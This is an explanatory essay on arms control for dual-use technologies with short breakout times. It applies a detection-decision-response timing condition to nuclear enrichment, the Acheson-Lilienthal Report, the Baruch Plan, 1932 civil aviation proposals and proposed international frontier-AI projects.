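# Arms control for dual-use technologies with short breakout times: inspection, sanctions and the lessons of nuclear energy

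## What breakout time is and why it decides whether an agreement protects anyone

A dual-use technology is one whose materials, equipment or knowledge have both civil uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. Nuclear energy is the standard example, because the machines that make fuel for a power station can also make the core of a bomb. Chemistry, biotechnology, aviation and artificial intelligence (AI) are also dual-use. Governments have tried to restrict the dangerous uses of such technologies through arms control agreements, in which states accept limits on what they build, test or deploy on condition that others do the same.

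A state that keeps an arms control agreement gives up a capability that another member may be acquiring in secret. It is safe only if it can find the violation and respond before the violator has finished. Its safety therefore depends less on the wording of the ban than on how long the forbidden step takes and how long the other members need to stop it or cancel its benefit.

### Why a simple ban is hard

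A ban is easy to police when the banned object has no civilian counterpart. Satellites can count missile silos because silos are large, fixed and unlike anything in the civilian economy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), in comparing AI with older arms control problems, points out that a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological agent. AI poses the same problem because one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors have to look closely to distinguish these uses, and in doing so they learn industrial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

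Banning only the last, purely military step gives little protection. Civil and military work share most of the earlier steps, so a state can lawfully complete those and then need only a short time to build a weapon. Banning the shared steps would give far more warning, but it would also deprive everyone of the power stations, medicines or software that made the technology worth having.

Uranium for power stations and uranium for bombs go through most of the same steps. Miners dig the ore, and chemical plants convert it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Centrifuges enrich the uranium by spinning the gas at high speed to raise that share, and operators link the machines into cascades to do it at scale. Power stations use uranium at 3–5% and research reactors use it at up to 20%, while weapons grade is by convention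 90% or more, according to ECFR's *A guide to uranium enrichment*. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) estimates that reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90%. This is because a kilogram of uranium-235 sits in roughly 140 kilograms of natural uranium but in only 5 kilograms of the 20% product, so the centrifuges have done most of the sorting by then. Bombs can also be made with plutonium, which forms inside reactors as uranium fuel burns and must be chemically extracted from the spent fuel. Both routes use installations that also have civil uses.

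### Breakout, open and secret

Breakout is a member's rapid move, open or secret, from permitted activity to the capability that the agreement forbids. Breakout time is how long that move takes. For uranium, the term conventionally has a narrower meaning, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) uses it this way. "Enough" usually means one significant quantity, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be excluded. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* gives this as about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, of which about 25 kilograms is uranium-235.

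Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a state has, how efficient they are, and how much uranium it has already enriched and to what level. The stockpile can matter as much as the centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association, before an interim deal in 2013 Iran ran more than 10,000 first-generation centrifuges and held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, which gave it a breakout time of two to three months. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to extend this to a year. By May 2025 Iran held a large stock enriched to 60%, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated its breakout time at "probably less than one week". The United States and Israel carried out air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, and the present state of the programme is unclear.

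A state with a breakout time of one week would need longer than that to build a bomb, because it must still turn the enriched gas into metal, shape a core, build the explosive system around it and fit the result to a missile. In 2022 US officials told the Congressional Research Service that Iran would need about a year for the work on the weapon itself. It still makes sense to end the count at enrichment, because inspectors can measure the output of enrichment plants, while the later work is easier to hide and harder to quantify. A short breakout time also does not show that a state intends to build a weapon. In the same year as the one-week estimate, US intelligence publicly assessed that Iran was not building one.

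A state can break out openly, using its declared plants to make weapons material and accepting that everyone will know. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) leaves this "overt breakout" aside because open diversion itself provides the warning that monitoring is meant to give. The state can instead run a parallel programme in plants it has never declared. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, calls this "sneak-out" and argues that it is much more likely. The IAEA had by then found six countries in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities that they should have reported, and none had openly taken declared material that was under inspection.

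Six cases are a small sample, and inspection probably explains part of the pattern, since it makes cheating at a declared plant easier to detect. But the one-year estimate for Iran assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, so it gave the breakout time for a route that violators have tended to avoid.

### From violation to answer

Responding effectively to a violation takes several steps, and each takes time. First, someone has to detect the violation, which requires satellites, inspectors and intelligence services to collect data and analysts to interpret it. Iran resumed tunnelling into a mountain near Qom in 2006 for what became a secret enrichment plant, and declared it only in September 2009, when Western agencies were about to expose it.

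Governments then have to agree on a finding. Amy Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written for the Congressional Research Service, describes this stage as essentially political, because the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt and the treaty text may not settle what counts as a breach. Disputes over a finding can outlive the agreement. The United States and Russia accused each other of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The treaty's joint commission could not resolve the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

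Once a violation is found, the other parties must decide whether to complain privately, impose sanctions, build new weapons, withdraw from the treaty or do something else. Their response then needs time to work, because sanctions have to hurt enough to change a government's mind and new weapons take time to produce.

An agreement protects its members if all of this fits inside the breakout time:

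*D* + *C* + *E* < *B*

Here *D* is the time from the start of the violation to its detection, *C* is the time other states take to agree on a finding and choose a response, *E* is the time the response takes to have its effect, and *B* is the breakout time. Strictly, the right-hand side should be the response window, which is the time other states have to detect a violation, decide and act before the violator gains a lasting advantage. The response window equals the breakout time if the violator gains that advantage as soon as it has the forbidden capability. For a first uranium bomb the window is probably longer, because the weapon itself still has to be built, but prudent governments do not count on the extra time.

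*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same condition to a mutual pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader keeps its lead only if it can detect the breach and restart its own programme before the follower catches up, or if the pause is due to end before then anyway. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks as computing power grows.

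An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on *B*. Suppose inspectors need eight months to find a violation, governments need six to agree and decide, and sanctions need fourteen to force a halt.

| Months | Breakout in three years | Breakout in six months, same response | Breakout in six months, faster response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (*D*) | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Finding and decision (*C*) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
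| Effect (*E*) | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 28 | 5 |
| Breakout time (*B*) | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Margin | 8 to spare | 22 too late | 1 to spare |

With a breakout time of three years, the sanctions succeed with eight months to spare. With six months, the same institutions fail badly, and better inspection would not be enough, because even if inspectors caught the violation on its first day, the rest of the response would take twenty months, more than three times the breakout time. The total falls below six months only with a different kind of response, one that governments can agree on within weeks and that works within a couple of months. Even then, a one-month delay would use up the whole margin.

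An open dash reduces *D* to almost nothing and leaves the other two terms unchanged. A secret programme usually has a longer *B*, because the state has to build the hidden plant first, but a longer *D* may cancel out the gain.

The weakest part of an agreement need not be technical. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s believed that the United States lacked the military means or political will to respond to Soviet violations, even if it found them. They concluded that the treaties were a bad bargain however good the monitoring was. In the terms used here, they thought *C* had no upper limit.

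### The standard in US-Soviet arms control

American officials nevertheless judged treaties with the Soviet Union by a version of this condition. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration thought this too lax because it expected Moscow to break some terms even when doing so brought no military gain. It asked for "effective verification", which would also catch smaller breaches that called for a political response. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two standards were much the same in practice.

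Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, explained the standard in a December 1987 speech, which appears in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles. Only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against that, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on US soil. But the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without revealing them, so Nitze did not consider a few missiles in a barn a militarily significant violation.

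That argument was sound for the INF Treaty, but it transfers poorly. It depended on the weapon needing a large, visible organisation and on the opponent having many weapons in reserve. Nitze expected NATO to keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the missiles were removed. For a state with no nuclear weapons, the first bomb is significant, and 27 kilograms of uranium metal takes up about a litre and a half.

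Nuclear trade and safeguards rules contain related tests. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, told a senator that a 1978 US law requires officials to give foremost consideration to "timely warning" of any diversion when they decide whether to approve the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel abroad. Timely means well before the other state could turn the material into an explosive. The IAEA's objective, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, which covers only *D*. A fuller test in the Foreign Service Journal (2009) also considers whether remedies exist that can reverse the damage in time.

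Some treaties have not relied on any such test. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads contained no verification provisions, because the Bush administration held that neither side had an interest in evading it. A state may keep an agreement for many reasons, and the timing condition matters when those reasons fail.

### Why uranium has an agreed measure and AI has none

Analysts can argue about Iran's centrifuges because they agree on what they are calculating. Physics fixes the relation between centrifuges, stockpile and output, and the IAEA's significant quantity gives analysts a common endpoint. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems existing at a given time, has neither a fixed relation of this kind nor an agreed endpoint. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification rests on physical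 measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting potential harm in advance.

The nearest substitute is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Inspectors can monitor it because a large training run is visible and can leave evidence before the model is finished. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As Daley explains, more efficient training methods get more capability out of the same compute, and some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when in use, without a new training run. Where to set a threshold is a political choice about how much risk to accept. Inspectors also have less room to be late, because a model can be copied once it exists. Daley concludes that a regime which finds a forbidden run only after that point "provides information, not a warning".

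The end point of a breakout is harder to define. Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader, but says this is an assumption. In the same model, a leader that completes its three-year pause while the follower cheats, and then restarts, still reaches the highest level of capability first. Whether the follower's temporary lead would matter depends on what it could do with that lead, and there is no agreed answer. Any breakout time for AI therefore depends on what someone chooses to count as a breakout.

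### The main positions

Governments and researchers have proposed very different ways of meeting the condition, and the disagreement is as old as the United Nations. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the first important US-Soviet quarrel over disarmament was about how controls would relate to the elimination of nuclear weapons, rather than the amount of inspection.

Three of the positions date from 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by American consultants, already estimated how much warning a violation would give. It rejected inspection of national programmes as inadequate on its own and proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run the dangerous activities. Bernard Baruch, who took the American plan to the UN, added swift penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted to prohibit the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

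None of these became the system in use today. Instead, from the late 1950s states kept their own nuclear programmes and accepted IAEA inspection of them, and the 2015 Iran deal added limits on enrichment to lengthen the breakout time. Current proposals for AI borrow from this model, with verified limits on compute and training. Others rely less on penalties of any kind and more on countermeasures: rearmament, military strikes or sabotage. Fujimoto and Benz cite one such scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance in AI before it succeeded.

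## International ownership of dangerous activities: the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the United States could accept international control of atomic energy without endangering itself. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three industrial executives. The consultants toured the bomb plants, spent seven weeks on almost nothing else, and reported in March.

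*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed transferring the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry from individual countries to an international Atomic Development Authority. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The State Department published it as a basis for discussion, without committing the government to anything.

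### Why the consultants gave up on inspecting national plants

The consultants concluded unanimously that a system in which nations renounced the bomb but ran their own nuclear industries under international inspection offered no prospect of security. This was the common proposal at the time, and the consultants had begun by trying to make it work.

One problem with inspection was the amount of work it required. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough on its own. The consultants cited an estimate that one national diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would also see industrial secrets. The consultants expected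 Americans to resent this intrusion as much as anyone.

The consultants also doubted that good people would become inspectors. They called the motive of inspectors who only audit and police "pathetically inadequate" to the task, and feared that the work would attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. Such a staff would soon fall behind the engineers at the plants. Inspectors cannot search for a process they have never heard of, and an operator who means to cheat will keep new discoveries secret.

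The consultants were most concerned about national rivalry. If countries may lawfully make bomb material and have only promised not to put it in bombs, they have grounds to suspect each other, and that suspicion gives them a reason to start secret programmes. Each inspection is also a public challenge to the host country's honesty. The consultants thought no amount of technical skill could keep a treaty from failing under these pressures.

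Inspection of declared plants has worked better than the Acheson-Lilienthal Report expected, since the violators that the IAEA had caught by 2014 relied on hidden work instead. The report argued that international ownership would make hidden work easier to find.

### How a monopoly changes the inspector's task

The plan relies on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so nobody can start making bomb material without it. Reactors can also turn thorium into an explosive, but they need a substantial amount of uranium to start. Rich deposits of both metals occur only in special geological conditions, and in 1946 neither had much commercial use. An international body could therefore hope to find and control the supply. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

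Under their plan, the Authority would own or lease every useful deposit, do all the mining and refining, and run every plant that made bomb material. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever the ore was for. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light" and wanted a system built on such danger signals, which are visible acts that are illegal in themselves, so nobody has to prove intent. Building a reactor to make plutonium or interfering with one of the Authority's plants would also be danger signals.

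Under an international monopoly on uranium mining, an inspector only has to show that a mine exists outside the monopoly, whereas under national ownership the inspector has to show that a lawful mine is serving an unlawful purpose. In the timing condition, this shortens detection (*D*), because surveyors are looking for something that should not exist at all. It shortens the argument over a finding (*C*) even more, because a dispute about whether a mine exists is far easier to resolve than the one that ended the INF Treaty.

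The case is weaker for a well-hidden operation. The consultants conceded that camouflage or a remote site could make any one illegal operation much harder to find, but they thought no country could conceal all of the many large and unusual undertakings needed to get from mine to bomb. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government for access. This could easily take months, and the consultants did not explain what would happen if the government refused.

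### Which activities were dangerous and which were safe

The consultants did not want the Authority to own everything, because they thought a total monopoly would be hard to live under and would lose public support. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning that material into a weapon.

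| Activity | Class | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Enriching uranium by any method then known | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Operating reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority |
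| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | Anyone |
| Operating small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Nations and private bodies, under licence |
| Operating power reactors on denatured fuel, with no uranium or thorium added | Safe, but marginal | Nations and private bodies, under licence and some supervision |

Denatured fuel is plutonium or uranium-235 mixed with another isotope of the same element, which is supposed to make it unsuitable for explosives but leave it usable in a reactor. The Authority would lease this fuel to governments, and the lease would give the Authority's staff the right to enter the reactors. The consultants hoped that these visits would consist mostly of engineering advice, with inspection as a by-product.

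The safe reactors needed fuel from the Authority's own dangerous reactors. While making that fuel, the dangerous reactors would have generated about one kilowatt for each kilowatt the safe ones produced, so about half of all nuclear power would have remained an international monopoly.

### Who may redraw the line, and why the Authority must do research

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, so they gave the Authority the job of continually re-examining it. The charter would fix the clear cases, but they left open whether changes to borderline cases would need the approval of individual nations, or only of a UN organ such as the Security Council, or whether the Authority could make them by itself. They also asked how the Authority could take an activity back from nations once new discoveries had shown it to be dangerous. They believed this problem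 was manageable but offered no method for solving it. This is a serious gap, because by the time of such a discovery, governments and companies would have built reactors and would depend on them for electricity.

Whoever decides which activities are dangerous has to know the technology at least as well as the people being inspected. For this reason Barnard and colleagues insisted that the inspecting body also run plants and do research, including research on atomic explosives. They gave the example of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were enormous and used huge amounts of power. They wrote that nothing in nature required this, and that the people guarding against a bomb had to be the first to learn of a better method. The much smaller centrifuge plants of later decades confirmed that enrichment did not require plants the size of those at Oak Ridge.

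Running the industry would also have helped the Authority inspect it. The Authority could have left a deposit unmined if its output would be hard to audit, or chosen the enrichment method that was easier to monitor. It could also have offered scientists a more attractive career than policing. But the plan would have concentrated the world's best knowledge of bomb design in a single organisation with an international staff.

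### The answer to breakout

The Authority's plants would still be on some country's territory, and that country could send in troops. The consultants wrote that a UN military guard might be desirable, but that it could be little more than a token against the host's own forces.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's main protection was to spread the plants, reactors and stockpiles among countries, so that no country would gain a lead by seizing those on its soil. The report called this a strategic balance and proposed writing it into the charter, where it would survive a change of policy at the Authority. The balance would take priority over economics. A country short of coal might want a large plutonium plant for its electricity, but whether it got one would depend on the balance.

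The Authority would also make a seizure less useful. It would keep stocks of bomb-grade material as small as sensible engineering allowed, design its plants to minimize danger, and hold material in denatured or dilute form wherever it could. A government that took over a plant would then have little material ready for a bomb. The seizure would also be a dramatic warning to other countries, which could respond by taking over the plants on their own territory.

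Barnard and colleagues estimated that after a seizure a country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to significantly influence the outcome of a war. Diverting fuel from a "safe" power reactor would take longer, because the country would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste products and the denaturant from the fuel, and build weapons plants. Making even a small number of bombs this way might take two or three years.

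The two estimates have different end points, and both include the time needed to make the weapons, which a modern breakout time excludes. The consultants published no calculation for either estimate, and noted that security rules had prevented them from publishing some of their evidence. The one-year figure also assumed that the Authority had dispersed its plants and kept its stocks small.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report contains no sanctions, no automatic military action and no voting rule for punishing a violator. It leaves other nations to act "either alone or in concert". The consultants said that for the United States this meant taking over the plants on its soil and preparing for atomic war. Baruch's later version of the plan added penalties.

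Such a response cancels the violator's advantage but does not stop the violator. It would fail the timing condition if the aim were to stop it, because a second country starting from similar plants needs about as long to build bombs as the first. If both countries have equivalent plants, the violator's lead is only the time that the others take to notice and start work, or *D* + *C*. After an open seizure, *D* is close to zero, and *C* can be short too, since each government can act without waiting for an international vote. The arrangement would work even if the Authority or the UN itself collapsed, and the consultants had expressly wanted it to survive such a collapse.

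The arrangement proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have protected only countries that had plants to take over. The report referred to removing the insecurity of "the major powers", and a small country without a plant would have had to rely on one of those powers.

### Objections to the plan, and replies

Denaturing was the first part of the plan to draw criticism. Other scientists objected to it within weeks, and so did General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, who had sat on Acheson's committee and signed the letter recommending the report. The consultants had themselves warned that a determined state could remove the denaturant and that new bomb designs might make it useless, and they had cited it as an example of why the line between safe and dangerous activities would need constant review. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe,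 2021) describes denaturing as a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out.

Even with that caution, the plan as written fails without effective denaturing. Two of the three activities the consultants listed as safe used denatured fuel, and national governments could be allowed to run power stations only because the fuel was denatured. Otherwise, the Authority would have had to own nearly the whole industry, which the consultants thought intolerable, or leave usable bomb material in national hands, which they thought hopeless. The estimate of two or three years also included the time needed to remove the denaturant. The one-year estimate for seized plants is less affected because it also relied on dispersal and small stockpiles, though it too assumed that the Authority would denature its stocks where practicable.

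A second objection is that a successful response to a seizure would leave every country racing to build bombs. The country that planned the seizure would probably be ahead, because it could secretly prepare bomb designs and workshops, which leave fewer traces than a mine or an enrichment plant. Fearing this, other governments might seize the plants on their own territory at the first rumour. The plan would also have placed plants able to make bomb material in countries that had none.

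The consultants replied that the alternative was worse. Without control, they expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years, leaving several countries with secret programmes and no warning of a surprise attack. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, sooner than they or most officials in Washington had expected. A race that begins with a public signal and a year's notice is better than one that begins in secret. This is a good reason to prefer the plan to no plan, but it does not show that the race would end peacefully.

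The transition was the hardest part of the plan to defend to anyone outside the United States. The Authority's first task would be to survey and take control of raw materials, which meant sending geologists into other countries. The United States did not have to stop making bombs when the Authority began work, and the American plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, where plutonium was made, would pass to the Authority only later. Barnard and colleagues told American readers, in a report that officials in Moscow could also read, that if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

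One reply to this objection was that the United States would have to disclose theoretical knowledge early, which Acheson's committee calculated might shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by as much as a year. Another was that no nation would legally own bombs, bomb material or the plants to make it once the plan was complete. The consultants also regarded the order of the steps as negotiable, since it affected whether other countries would accept the plan but not whether it would work.

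Zaidi and Dafoe consider that separation too simple. They argue that any staged process favours one side at some stage, and that this is harder to resolve when the two sides disagree about how much each stage is worth. They also argue that any monitoring open enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its existence. Historians also think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control, so a fairer schedule might not have been enough.

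### The 1932 proposals for civil aviation

Governments had already considered international ownership of civil aviation, which had a much shorter breakout time than nuclear energy because a civil aircraft could then be made into a military one just by adding weapons. When they discussed limiting or abolishing bombers at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, they found that they also had to deal with airliners. According to the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), the conference's Air Commission had agreed that any limit on air forces depended on preventing the military use of civil aviation.

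The French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed to internationalise civil air transport and give the League an armed force. According to the press report *Armed Disarmament*, this force would have included a fleet of large bombers. In November the British Conservative leader Stanley Baldwin warned Parliament that the bomber would always get through. He then spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control (*World police for world peace*, 2009). Britain brought proposals of this kind to Geneva in February 1933. The British minister Anthony Eden argued that air forces could not be abolished unless civil aviation was also controlled, and the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that such control was neither feasible nor desirable for the United States (*Control of Aviation*).

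British manufacturers also objected, fearing that an international body would share out aircraft construction on political grounds, according to the Evening Post's *Aircraft Quota* (1932). A federation quoted in the Hokitika Guardian (1932) predicted that leadership in aviation would pass to whichever industrial countries stayed outside the scheme. Time's *Arms for Disarmament* reported that German delegates complained they could find no disarmament in Tardieu's speech. They may have been right to be suspicious, since French archives cited in *France and the World Disarmament Conference* support a contemporary's charge that the officials who devised the plan did not intend to disarm.

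The consultants of 1946 had an easier case than the French plan for aviation. Nuclear energy was not yet a commercial industry, so there were no companies to expropriate, as there were in aviation. More importantly, a country that seized a uranium plant would still have been a long way from a bomb, while a seized airliner could carry bombs almost at once. Spreading airliners evenly among countries would not have given anyone time to respond, so the French plan needed an international bomber force, while the consultants needed only a token guard. International ownership protects against breakout only if a country still has a lot of work to do after seizing the facilities.

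### Would a single international AI project follow the same logic?

Several writers have proposed putting advanced AI under one international body. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want a single facility to have the sole right to develop it. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation (the paper suggests 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations) and require cloud companies to enforce the ban. AI systems built for narrow tasks would remain unrestricted.

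Much of this follows the 1946 pattern. A large training run outside the facility would be illegal whatever its purpose, so it would serve as a danger signal. The body holding the monopoly would also do the research. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly argue that inspection alone is not enough, because checking a model after someone has built it is too late if it can acquire dangerous abilities during training. They do not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

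Compute takes the place of uranium in this scheme, but it is a weaker choke point. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that better algorithms may weaken the link between compute and capability, so they propose lowering the threshold over time. Each reduction would make more existing work illegal, and the consultants did not solve the problem of how to take activities back. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already a major commercial technology, developed mainly by private companies and used worldwide. In that respect, it is more like aviation in 1932 than nuclear energy in 1946.

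MAGIC also has no strategic balance. It calls for one extremely secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore. If a government seized that site, no other country would have an equivalent to fall back on. The proposal mentions a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, but to improve research rather than to create a strategic balance.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, deals with seizure more directly. It proposes that a coalition of democracies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and ban other frontier training on their territory. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's data centres would be spread among the founding members, with half in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member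 would have access to kill switches. Each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking full control once AGI exists.

The consultants wanted every major power to be able to match a violator, whereas this plan is meant to leave the violator with nothing usable. That suits AI better, because someone who steals a finished model can run it without first building a weapons industry, so there may be no equivalent of the year's delay. But the kill switches and encryption have to work against a country that holds half the data centres and 52% of the votes, and the note includes the encryption only if it is technically feasible. China would probably remain outside. A non-member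 that trained its own frontier model would break no promise, and the project could only cut it off from AI-related trade. Forethought also lists slow bureaucracy and concentration of power among the drawbacks.

Concentration of power is a larger worry for AI than it was for atomic energy in 1946. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a global project as one possible condition for relaxing limits on AI. Such a project could end the race that prevents companies from slowing down, but Finke argues that it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and might become powerful compared with any single signatory. The Atomic Development Authority could not have defended its facilities against a host government, whereas the members of a successful AI project might need protection from it.

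*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) repeats a political criticism once made of the nuclear regime, that a club of technologically advanced states would entrench inequality between countries. It also reports Boudreaux's argument that the superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other, and that a comparable bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

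An international AI project might not produce a balance of power even if its data centres were spread evenly among countries. In 1946, similar plants in different countries were supposed to provide that balance, so that a country that started a few weeks after another would be at little disadvantage. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons have little strategic value once a state can be sure of retaliating, and they see no obvious similar plateau for AI. If there is none, a country that seized its share of the data centres first could keep extending its lead while the others were still getting started.

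## Swift penalties without a veto: the Baruch Plan

The consultants of 1946 designed a system that would warn of a violation, and they deliberately left the response to individual governments. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, had told them at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the UN Security Council. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt, thought that a plan without penalties gave too little security. President Truman had chosen him to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had set up in January 1946 to draft proposals for control. Baruch persuaded Truman to approve penalties for violators and an exception to the veto, and he presented the revised plan to the commission on 14 June.

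### What Baruch kept and what he changed

*The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept most of the earlier design, including the danger signals and the strategic balance. Its Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, license and inspect the others, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives.

Baruch was vaguer about the mines. The consultants had wanted the Authority to own or lease every useful deposit, but Baruch spoke of bringing uranium and thorium under its "dominion", with controls that would vary by deposit. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership. His deputy, John Hancock, argued that a country would never accept it for mines that its economy depended on and that produced uranium as a by-product. The drawback of the compromise was that inspectors would again have to check where the ore went if a country kept running its own mine.

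Baruch also had less confidence in denatured fuel than the consultants had. He told the commission that the public seemed to have overestimated it as a safety measure, though he still proposed to lease it to national reactors. If denaturing gained less time than the consultants had hoped, other states would have to respond faster to a violation.

### Five violations and no veto

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five violations:

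1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
2. illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or in breach of one

Governments would agree on the penalties when they wrote the treaty, so that nobody would have to negotiate them in a crisis. Baruch wanted them to be "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible", but he did not specify them and left their severity to the negotiators. He also suggested that the UN could punish individuals, on the principles the Allies were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg.

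The five violations differ greatly in gravity, and include both turning inspectors away and dropping a bomb. A later American memorandum to the commission nevertheless treated all five as serious threats to the peace, for the Security Council to answer. The fourth violation, wilful interference, also brought back the question of intent, which the consultants had tried to remove. A government could call a locked gate a misunderstanding, and arguing over whether it was wilful would use up time that the fixed penalties were supposed to save.

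Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. Any of the five could therefore veto penalties against itself or an ally. Baruch proposed that they give up the veto for atomic violations and keep it for everything else. The American delegation later argued that this respected the principle of great-power unanimity, because each power would consent in advance by signing the treaty.

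Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over penalties reversed the American position. American officials had supported the veto when they helped draft the UN Charter, because the administration would not let the UN order American forces into action without American consent. Baruch's exception would have bound the United States too, but at less risk. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, who says the Soviet government believed the United States had an unfair advantage in the Security Council.

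Baruch's plan would have prevented any one state from vetoing these penalties, but the Council would still have had to meet, agree that a violation had taken place and vote for a response. People on both sides of the debate therefore overstated the matter when they called the penalties automatic.

### The argument from time

Baruch argued against the veto on the grounds that a violator might need little time to build a bomb, telling the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". He thought another country starting from nothing might take several years. But once the basic knowledge had spread and the Authority had built plants in several countries, a country that seized one of them might have a bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

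On these figures, the plan itself would have shortened the breakout time from several years to one. Baruch hoped designing safer plants and suppressing secret preparations would lengthen it, but he said no one could give more than a general estimate.

In the timing condition, Baruch's changes shorten the finding and decision (*C*). Governments do not have to debate the penalty if the treaty already specifies it, and no single power can delay the decision indefinitely. The changes do not shorten detection (*D*), which may take a long time if the plant is hidden. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), General Groves told Baruch's team in August that it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge enrichment processes in one of the larger American industrial plants. If Groves was right, much of the 12 months could pass before anyone had a case to put to the Council.

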